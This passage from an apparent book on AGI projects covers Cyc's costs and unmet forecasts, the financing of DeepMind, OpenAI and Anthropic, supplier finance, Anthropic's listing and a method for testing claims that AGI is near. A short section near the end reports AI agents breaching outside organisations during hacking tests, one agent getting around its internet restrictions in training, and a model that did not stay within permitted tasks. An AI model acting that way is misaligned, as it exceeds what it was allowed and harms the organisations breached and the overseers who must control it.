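Liu estimates that by 2022 Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions. He pieced these totals together from scattered figures that Lenat and Cycorp had released, because nobody has published full accounts. The number of assertions is the most reliable of the three estimates, since Cycorp claimed more than 25 million in 2021. The cost and labour estimates do not independently support each other, because $200 million is 2,000 person-years at the $100,000 a year that Liu found typical.

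Liu's totals are also hard to reconcile with his figures for shorter periods. He estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and $0.70 after 2015, but his totals of $200 million and 30 million assertions give an average of about $6.70. Either assertions cost much more in the remaining years, or the estimates are only rough.

Accounts of Cyc's early spending differ even more. Cycorp says on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the decade after the mid-1980s, while Liu puts the total at $60 million by 2002. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the work had taken about a hundred person-years, which would have cost $10 million at Liu's rate. Computers and overheads could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

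The 2,000 person-years and the 150 in the 1985 plan cover different work, so their ratio does not show that Cyc took 13 times as much work as expected. Liu reads the 150 as the labour for the plan's first two phases, but it covers only the staff who would copy and edit encyclopedia articles, at one paragraph a day. It leaves out the researchers, who would write the first articles and half of the common-sense knowledge much more slowly. The 2,000 person-years cover nearly four decades of work, including projects for customers.

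By 1995, after its first decade, Cyc had used about a hundred person-years of labour, less than the plan had allowed for data entry alone, so Lenat's team could argue that it had fewer people than planned. That excuse became much weaker over the following decades, as the company added far more labour and the system still did not learn on its own.

Assertions also differ in difficulty. Lenat's team estimated that a single common-sense rule took about 80 minutes to work out, enter and test. A million such rules would take almost 700 person-years, so most of the million assertions Cyc had by 1995 must have been simpler. An intelligence specialist with light training could enter up to 100 facts an hour into the Terrorism Knowledge Base. Much of Cyc's later growth may therefore have come from easy material, which might explain the falling cost per assertion just as well as any progress in learning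 would.

### What outsiders could test

Lenat did not release the full system. From 2001 Cycorp offered OpenCyc, a small part of the knowledge base that anyone could use, and researchers could apply for a larger version called ResearchCyc. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying people were mistaking it for Cyc itself, and ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Liu found that most of the technical documentation disappeared from the web between 2014 and 2016, and suspects Cycorp removed it as it turned to commercial work.

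Cycorp could have published test scores without revealing its customers' data or its own methods, which a company has good reasons to keep secret. In 2015 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote that no systematic evaluation of Cyc had been published, though some organisations had evaluated it privately. Both were sympathetic to AI based on logic, but they could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with specialised work such as medical records.

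One suitable test, the Winograd schema challenge, was already public. Researchers had made it a standard test, using pairs of sentences like "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". The change makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the police. Lenat had argued that a computer needs common sense to decide who "they" are, and he often said the test would distinguish true understanding from imitation. Liu could not find a score for Cyc. By 2020 language models were answering about 90% of the questions correctly. They may rely on patterns in text, so their scores do not prove they have common sense, but Lenat had expected statistical methods to fail on such sentences.

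### Business, experiment or route to AGI?

Cycorp has been a modest success as a business. A speaker at a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers called it the last large company of its kind. It is less clear what customers gained from its common-sense knowledge. Liu says the known applications resemble products that IBM and Oracle sell, and he found no evidence that Cyc's supposed higher intelligence gave it an advantage. In unverified accounts, anonymous former employees say that programmers often solved a customer's problem with custom code while managers credited Cyc's general reasoning.

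Cyc tested an idea that no small project could have tested. Its developers learned that large knowledge bases need separate contexts, and that many specialised reasoning programs can work better than one general one. They also tested Lenat's central prediction at a much larger scale than they had first thought necessary. However, it is hard to learn from the failure without access to the system. Cyc might have lacked important knowledge, stored it in an unsuitable form or been unable to find the right assertion when needed, and each explanation would suggest a different next project.

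Cyc has not delivered AGI. It never began to teach itself by reading or reached the experiments that Lenat planned as the final stage. Lenat's supporters can still argue that part of the method will prove necessary.

Marcus and Lenat made that case in a 2023 paper, published shortly before Lenat's death. They argued that language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, and that users often cannot see how a model reached them. A system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact it used. They proposed combining the two. For example, a language model could translate English into logic, and Cyc could check the conclusions. This is a good argument for explicit reasoning in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. It defends a smaller role for Cyc than Lenat first planned, and it holds whether or not Cyc ever learned by itself.

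Liu thinks the proposal undermines Lenat's original argument. Lenat had said that translating ordinary English requires common sense, and that neural networks could not acquire common sense unless a large body of knowledge was entered first. By 2023, Lenat and Marcus thought ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood language better than Cyc did, and they hoped such systems would do the translation. If these systems can do it, either they have acquired a good deal of common sense from text or the task requires less of it than Lenat believed. Either way, entering knowledge by hand for forty years was not the only way to reach this point. Marcus can reply that translations that are usually correct are still not reliable, but then he has to show that Cyc would catch the errors.

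### Is patient funding enough?

Cyc shows that a capable team with a consistent plan and patient backers can still fail to build AGI. Lenat's group kept its leader and its main idea for almost forty years. It avoided the repeated searches for investors that took up much of Webmind's time, and its knowledge base grew past several of the sizes at which Lenat had expected learning to accelerate.

Cycorp's funding was steady but came to only about $5 million a year ($200 million over 38 years), and Lenat estimated that about half of it went to customer work that did not advance Cyc. Even if half the labour after 1995 did nothing for the main goal, about 1,050 person-years of useful work would remain, several times what the 1985 plan seems to have required for the encyclopedia. Therefore either the original estimate was far too low or the method could not do what Lenat expected.

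A larger budget might have helped if the main obstacle was the amount of knowledge, because more staff could have entered assertions faster. It would have helped much less if the main obstacle was turning ordinary language into logic, because faster entry would not have enabled the program to read. Lenat still described turning language into logic as an unsolved problem at the end of his life.

A single project cannot show how often patient funding works. Someone judging neural networks in 1995 might have reached the same verdict that critics now reach on Cyc. Cyc also combined steady funding with unusual secrecy and one man's firm rejection of other methods, so its history cannot show whether a more open project with the same money would have changed course sooner.

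## How investors and parent companies shape today's frontier laboratories

Cyc ran for almost forty years on about $5 million a year. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, or almost $5 million an hour. A laboratory can spend on that scale only if others will pay for it, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a different arrangement with their backers.

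### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind was just over three years old and had no significant product. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, no longer had to look for investors, a task that had taken up so much of Webmind's time. They also reportedly got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

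Google then covered years of losses, which appear in the accounts that DeepMind has to file in Britain.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | −£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million |

The losses of the first three years total about £1.25 billion, and in 2019 another company in Google's parent group, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. During this period DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and later won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the group was largely deciding how much to pay itself, and the 2020 profit does not show that the research had begun to cover its costs.

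DeepMind's founders spent several years negotiating with Google for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. The founders had little bargaining power by then because they had sold the company and depended on Google for money and computers.

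In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the laboratory whose researchers had helped invent the Transformer. Hassabis took charge of the combined group, so DeepMind gained people, computing power and influence inside Google. But its main job became building the Gemini models for Google's products. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to delay some research papers to protect its competitive position. That year Google also dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, so the protections DeepMind's founders wanted in 2014 seem mostly gone.

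### OpenAI's move from donations to investment

When OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. It later said that the non-profit had received about $130 million in donations. Elon Musk gave less than $45 million of that and left the board in 2018, after the other founders had refused to give him control.

OpenAI's leaders had decided by 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, far more than they could expect from donors. In March 2019 they created a company that could take investment but limited investors' returns, to 100 times their money for the first investors. Any profit beyond the limit would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's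 computers.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many also owned shares they were about to sell in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and most of its members left. The non-profit had the legal power to dismiss him, but in practice it could not keep him out when so many employees the company needed were threatening to leave.

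Later investors wanted a more conventional company and wrote this into their terms. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, planned to invest $40 billion in OpenAI but could cut this to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft received about 27%.

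OpenAI's restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits. The exchange probably favors the foundation if profits are moderate, since the foundation now shares in them from the start. It favors investors if profits are enormous, because only then would they have exceeded the limits.

### Contracts that depended on AGI

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights only to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the non-profit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. The board could therefore, in principle, end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

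The charter's definition was a poor basis for such a decision because "most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages, and a system might do a job well only when a person checks the result. The two companies' interests also conflicted, since OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would gain by disputing it for as long as possible.

In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before to define AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. It is much easier to measure profit than to compare a machine with a worker. But under this definition, a machine that could do every human job would not be AGI if competition kept its price close to its cost, while a very profitable set of office tools might qualify.

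The companies changed these terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists? | OpenAI's board, later with the profit test | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel must confirm it | The answer no longer affects OpenAI's payments |
| Which models can Microsoft use? | Those developed before AGI | All models until 2032, including any after AGI | The same, but Microsoft's licence is not exclusive |
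| How long does OpenAI share its revenue with Microsoft? | Until AGI or the end of the contract | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever the technology can do |
| Where can OpenAI sell access to its models? | Mainly through Microsoft's cloud | Mainly through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud company |

In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gave up its right to match rival suppliers' offers. The 2025 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The companies published only a summary of the later amendment, so it is unclear whether that condition still applies.

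Under the amendments, payments between the two companies depend much less on whether AGI is achieved. This makes commercial sense, because a supplier can hardly plan $250 billion of sales around a date that depends on a disputed definition. But the amendments also remove one of the few arrangements under which a claim to have built AGI would have cost somebody money and faced an independent check.

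### Anthropic's investors and votes

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. They had seen how much a laboratory could come to depend on one investor, and they arranged for their largest backers to have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of share with different votes:

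- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Members of the public buy shares with one vote each.
- Business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

The trust is the body most likely to put safety before profit, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to judging AI safety. The trust has not faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

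The voting rules kept Amazon and Google from controlling Anthropic through their shares, but both companies still became important to its business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, tied to performance targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to Anthropic, sell Claude to their cloud customers and develop competing models.

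Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through the three companies' cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Those companies can see Anthropic's prices and could favour their own models. Some of their investment was also tied to cloud sales. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025 alongside Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

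Anthropic has nevertheless refused at least one powerful customer's terms. It limited how the US armed forces could use its models, and in February 2026 the government designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. One judge ruled for the company, and another ruled for the government in a narrower case. Both sides are appealing. A company that got most of its income from military contracts, as Cycorp did for some years, would have found it much harder to refuse.

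Rapid sales growth has helped Anthropic resist such pressure. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic still depends heavily on a few buyers, as five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months.

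### The refinancing loop

OpenAI has described a loop in which revenue from better models pays for more computing power. But a frontier laboratory has to order that power years before it knows how much it will sell. When a model succeeds, investors and suppliers are more willing to support larger contracts, and the laboratory then needs more revenue or new investment to pay for them.

The loop worked well for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was about 14 times higher than a year earlier, and investors supplied another $65 billion in late May. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that each dollar spent on computing brought in less than 70 cents of revenue at the end of 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Over the same six months, the value of leases Anthropic had signed but not yet begun to use rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion.

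Growth at that pace can't continue for long, and a laboratory that plans for it may order too much computing capacity. Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it predicted tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. Four quarters at that rate would multiply it by about 4.7, slightly less than fivefold. Anthropic has not gone bankrupt, presumably because it did not order capacity for tenfold growth, but investors cannot check how much growth it assumed when it signed its contracts.

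The late-2026 figures for the two companies come from different kinds of evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $567 million | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |
| Latest run rate | More than $65 billion in July (anonymous sources) | Almost $50 billion in September (anonymous source) |
| Free cash flow | +$3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 | −$278 billion forecast for 2026–2030 |
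| Computing | $630 billion of contracts, 70% of which it cannot cancel | $856 billion of planned spending by the end of 2030 |
| Main evidence | Figures the company published or filed | Unaudited documents that journalists saw |

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment, and a negative figure means the company is burning cash. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting loss rather than spending. Some investors had lent Anthropic money that they could exchange for shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss as the shares became more valuable.

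The two operating results in the table are not directly comparable. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Including it would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion, which is more comparable with Anthropic's result.

Their revenue figures also differ in what they include. According to a Reuters report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners, which receive about 16% of the price, while OpenAI excludes such sales. If 48% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came through these partners, deducting their fees would leave $15.7 billion, still far above OpenAI's $10 billion. Excluding those sales entirely would leave $8.8 billion, which is less than OpenAI's figure. Reuters does not report how much OpenAI sells through cloud partners,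 so the exact size of Anthropic's lead is unclear.

This difference had already misled some investors. Reports in September put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, but in October the company told investors it was almost $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had used Anthropic's method to estimate OpenAI's August run rate at $40 billion, then added the 70% growth that OpenAI reported. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other suppliers fell after the correction. OpenAI now expects to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026).

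Totals for Anthropic's computing commitments vary for a similar reason. Bloomberg counted $417 billion in agreements signed since the end of 2025. Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion, including $441 billion that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The New York Times reached $807 billion by including deals whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

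The $441 billion in obligations is the most useful figure for judging risk, because Anthropic has the least room to reduce it. It equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has raised more since. It can meet its obligations for some time with that money, but most of the total will have to come from customers.

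### How slower growth would widen OpenAI's funding gap

OpenAI's forecasts leave it more dependent on new investors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a company presentation that the Financial Times had seen. OpenAI expects revenue of $36 billion in 2026, $350 billion in 2030 and $840 billion over the five years together. It plans to spend $856 billion on computing and $262 billion on everything else:

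840 − (856 + 262) = −$278 billion

The reports do not give revenue for the years in between. The middle column of this table shows one path that fits the published figures, and the last column shows revenue if each year's growth rate is a fifth lower. For example, revenue grows by 98% in 2027 instead of 122%.

| Year | Revenue as forecast | Revenue with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $36 billion | $36 billion |
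| 2027 | $80 billion | $71 billion |
| 2028 | $145 billion | $117 billion |
| 2029 | $229 billion | $172 billion |
| 2030 | $350 billion | $245 billion |
| Total | $840 billion | $641 billion |

If growth is a fifth slower and spending does not change, total revenue is 24% lower, but the gap grows by 72%, from $278 billion to $477 billion. The gap changes by a larger percentage because it is a small difference between two very large sums.

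OpenAI could cut some costs, since it would need fewer computers to serve fewer customers. If it saved 50 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, the gap would be about $378 billion, still $100 billion more than planned. How much it could save depends on how many of its computing contracts it can cancel. Slower growth would probably also lower its valuation, so it would have to sell a larger share of the company for each dollar it raised, at a time when it needed to raise more.

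OpenAI seems to be close to its forecast for 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises* reports that revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, which suggests about $22.4 billion for the first three quarters. OpenAI would need another $13.6 billion in the fourth to meet the forecast. September's run rate of $50 billion would produce $12.5 billion in a quarter, so modest growth would be enough.

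The later years are much harder to judge. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February and raised it to $856 billion in July. Yet in July it forecast burning less cash than the $305 billion it had forecast in May. Both changes make sense only if OpenAI expects the larger computing budget to bring in much more revenue. The July presentation also suggested that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028.

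### When suppliers finance their customers

Some of the money that laboratories spend on computing comes from the companies that sell it to them. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which then buys $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back, reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares for a net $3 billion in cash. The laboratory gets chips without spending its other funds.

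This can benefit both companies if the laboratory grows. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses the $3 billion and a customer, and its reported sales will have overstated how much others were willing to pay. Investors who valued the chipmaker by assuming that those sales would continue could lose far more than $3 billion.

In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD had instead rewarded OpenAI for buying its chips by giving it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI would gain this right as it bought the chips and AMD's share price rose.

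Suppliers also help laboratories obtain equipment with borrowed money. For example, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and in October 2026 Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion. Anthropic does not owe this debt, but its rent is supposed to repay it, so Broadcom would bear some of the loss if Anthropic could not pay.

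SoftBank has borrowed to invest in OpenAI. In September 2026 it raised $11.1 billion from the largest sale on record of high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more interest because lenders consider them risky. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business also expect much of their revenue to come from contracts with OpenAI, according to the Financial Times report in Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*. A problem at OpenAI could therefore damage several companies whose shares and bonds are in ordinary pension funds.

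### Does supplier finance signal a bubble?

Critics call supplier finance circular because suppliers invest money in a laboratory and then take it back as payment. They argue that this makes demand look stronger than it is, as happened in the late 1990s when equipment makers lent telephone companies the money to buy their products.

Many of the laboratories' customers are not their investors, which is the best evidence that money is not just circulating between the two. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Its business also generated more cash than it used in the first half of the year, which circulating money could not easily explain. It is also not strange for a supplier to invest in a growing customer, since the supplier may know the customer's business better than other investors do.

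Yet a laboratory can have real customers and still be overvalued. Some of those customers may be start-ups that pay for Claude with venture capital and would spend less if funding contracted. New Constructs, an independent research firm, valued Anthropic at $150 billion shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. These valuations are about 2 and 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, respectively. New Constructs and the investors who bought at the higher valuation disagree mostly about future growth and profits, which nobody can determine from current contracts.

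Supplier finance is therefore better evidence of how losses would spread than of whether prices are too high. If demand keeps growing quickly, suppliers will appear to have bought shares cheaply through the circular agreements. If growth slows, their sales and the value of their investments will fall at the same time.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Technology companies, including suppliers, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately, nearly a quarter of the combined total. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists these companies as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives a slightly different list that includes Amazon.

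Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and reached $115, then closed at about $97. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the company's closing value at $1.8 trillion, counting shares that employees and investors could still receive. Possible buyers had valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic's models changed little in those weeks, so most of the change in its valuation reflected investors' mood and their view of its finances.

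Many of the new shareholders will not have studied the company. One firm estimated that funds that track a stock-market index would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Most of Webmind's early investors could not judge its technology either, but they had chosen to invest in that particular company.

Journalists described Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to go public, although Elon Musk's xAI had merged with SpaceX, which listed in June. The listing gives Anthropic a new source of funds and lets early investors sell. It must also publish quarterly results, and shareholders may want it to avoid research that is slow to make money. Their limited votes reduce their influence, but a low share price would still make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff.

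A good first day of trading is weak evidence that such backing will last. Truist, an American bank, studied 32 of the largest listings and found that shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year of trading, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

### Laboratories that raised money before having a product

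A few laboratories have tried to avoid the pressure to release products quickly by raising large sums before they sell anything. Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. They said that safe superintelligence would be their first product and that their business model would protect the research from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

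In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that SSI was at less of a disadvantage than its budget suggested, because its rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers. They do, but OpenAI still spent an estimated $5 billion on research computing in 2024, more than SSI had raised in total. SSI's plan therefore depends on finding a better idea that it can test with far less computing power.

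SSI is not known to have released a model or a product, and one of its three founders left for Meta in 2025. Azoulay and colleagues found that biologists with long-term support pulled ahead only after four or five years, which suggests that 2026 is too early to call SSI a failure. The comparison is limited, though, because those scientists had strong records of their own and published as they went. SSI's investors may see more than the public does, but outsiders have only the founders' reputations to judge it by.

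Earlier laboratories give better evidence that shielding researchers from customer demands can work. DeepMind had few outside customers when it developed AlphaFold, and OpenAI trained its first three GPT models before it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Both published their results regularly, so their backers and other scientists could judge progress without sales figures. AlphaFold also faced a blind test in which it had to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

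Other new companies have moved towards products sooner. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released anything. Three months later it launched Tinker, a service that helps researchers adapt existing models. Such funding lets a laboratory operate for a while without revenue from customers, but richer rivals can still hire its staff. Several of Thinking Machines' founders have since left, two of them to return to OpenAI.

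Yann LeCun also has a chance to test his objection to language models, because his company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to develop the alternative he prefers. That is a large sum for an unfashionable approach and could pay for serious experiments, but it is less than OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for nine days of the third quarter.

### When money was not the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 while they had plenty of cash. In July, a group of AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

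On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also disclosed in its filing for the share sale that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

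OpenAI had to stop work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. It paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models used tools, such as a web browser. Later that month the press reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

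With more money, OpenAI could have hired more security engineers and improved its monitoring, but it would not immediately have known how to make the model stay within its limits. The problem resembles the unsolved scientific questions that held up the national programmes of the 1980s, except that the frontier laboratories already had systems capable enough to be dangerous when they misbehaved.

Fixed computing contracts give a laboratory a reason to keep its pauses short. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week. A two-week pause that left a fifth of the capacity idle would waste about $385 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, as it is less than 4% of the third quarter's adjusted loss. A six-month pause would do much more damage, mainly by delaying the models that were supposed to bring in new revenue.

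Competition adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants the rest of the industry to join any broader slowdown. That is reasonable if a pause by one company would only let a less careful rival take the lead, but every laboratory can use the same argument to wait for the others.

OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, but Altman said in September that it would not go ahead in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Some experts suspected that OpenAI was also worried about how the market would value a company with such large losses. OpenAI now expects to list in 2027.

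Bloomberg reported in September that new private funding could let OpenAI postpone its public listing by another quarter or two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*. OpenAI raised $15 billion in its autumn round, which would cover a little over three months of cash burn at the average rate in its own forecast, about $56 billion a year.

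## How to test a claim that AGI is nearly complete

A laboratory's accounts can show how long its money will last, but not how close it is to AGI. To check a near-completion claim, an outsider can follow six steps, none of which requires access to the project's code:

1. Write down the claim in its maker's own words, with its date, deadline, definition of AGI and any conditions.
2. List separately what the project has designed, what it has coded and what its system has done in front of other people.
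3. Look for tests that the project did not design, run or mark itself.
4. Find out whether the conditions came true.
5. Compare the deadline with the project's earlier and later ones.
6. Consult the record of similar claims, including the forecasts of sceptics.

A claim that AGI is nearly complete may be too vague to test. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that forecasts of ten years or more are often too imprecise to judge. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest rewording a vague prediction as the most reasonable version that evidence could contradict, without strengthening or weakening it to suit one's own side. For example, "our system will soon think like a person" might become "by 2030 it will learn most office jobs from the training a new employee gets". It is best to ask the project to agree to the new wording, because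 otherwise it can reject the test later.

Adams and colleagues warn that a convincing demonstration can still be very hard for other researchers to repeat unless the team specifies the system, its tasks and its environment. They also require a general system to take on new tasks without reprogramming. An outsider can easily check this by choosing a task after the team has stopped changing its software.

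### Why code and spending do not measure progress

Projects often report how much they have finished, as Webmind did when it estimated that its code was 85–90% complete. Calculating such a percentage requires knowing the total amount of work. Suppose a team has done 90 of a planned 100 person-years and reports that it is 90% finished. If the last component depends on an unsolved problem and takes 200 person-years instead of 10, the team had done only 31% of the work when it made that report. If the approach can't solve the problem at all, the percentage is meaningless. The share of the budget spent has the same weakness as a measure of progress.

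Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from "insight", meaning a new idea. People estimate grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but the promised dates are rarely absurd, even though the work is partly creative. By contrast, mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, which takes insight. A project's claim to be a certain percentage complete is therefore useful only if the project can show that only grind remains.

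Finished parts may also work badly together. If a task takes ten steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the task only about 60% of the time. Adams and colleagues cite a related warning by the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others without losing those it already meets. A list of abilities with a test for each is a better measure of progress than lines of code, although the last few abilities may be the hardest.

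### Schedule slip

On a project that is on time, the estimated time remaining falls by one year each year. Schedule slip measures how far a project departs from this:

slip = (new finishing date − old finishing date) ÷ years between the two forecasts

A slip of 0 means the project is on time, and a slip of 0.5 means its expected finish date moves back six months each year. At a slip of 1, the project gets no closer to finishing, and above 1 the time remaining grows. If slip stays at some value s below 1, a project whose team estimates R years left will really need R/(1 − s) years. A five-year estimate then becomes ten years at a slip of 0.5, and twenty-five at 0.8.

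Lenat's forecasts for Cyc give these figures:

| Year of forecast | Expected date | Years remaining | Slip since the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 1995 | 10 | – |
| 1990 | 1995 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | About 2005 | 10 | 2 |
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 | 1 |

Cyc was forecast to reach its goal in ten years in 1985, and again in 2001. Its expected completion date therefore moved back 16 years in 16 years, a slip of 1. The figure is rough because the goal grew from most of a desk encyclopedia to all human knowledge, and the original completion date of 1995 was only a hope.

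Cyc appeared to be exactly on time in 1990 because Lenat had not changed its target year. A fixed target year can hide a project's slip until the deadline arrives, so a backer should ask for interim milestones. Some slip is normal in research. A falling slip is a good sign, because a team whose slip goes from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 is probably learning how much work remains.

### How much should a claim change one's mind?

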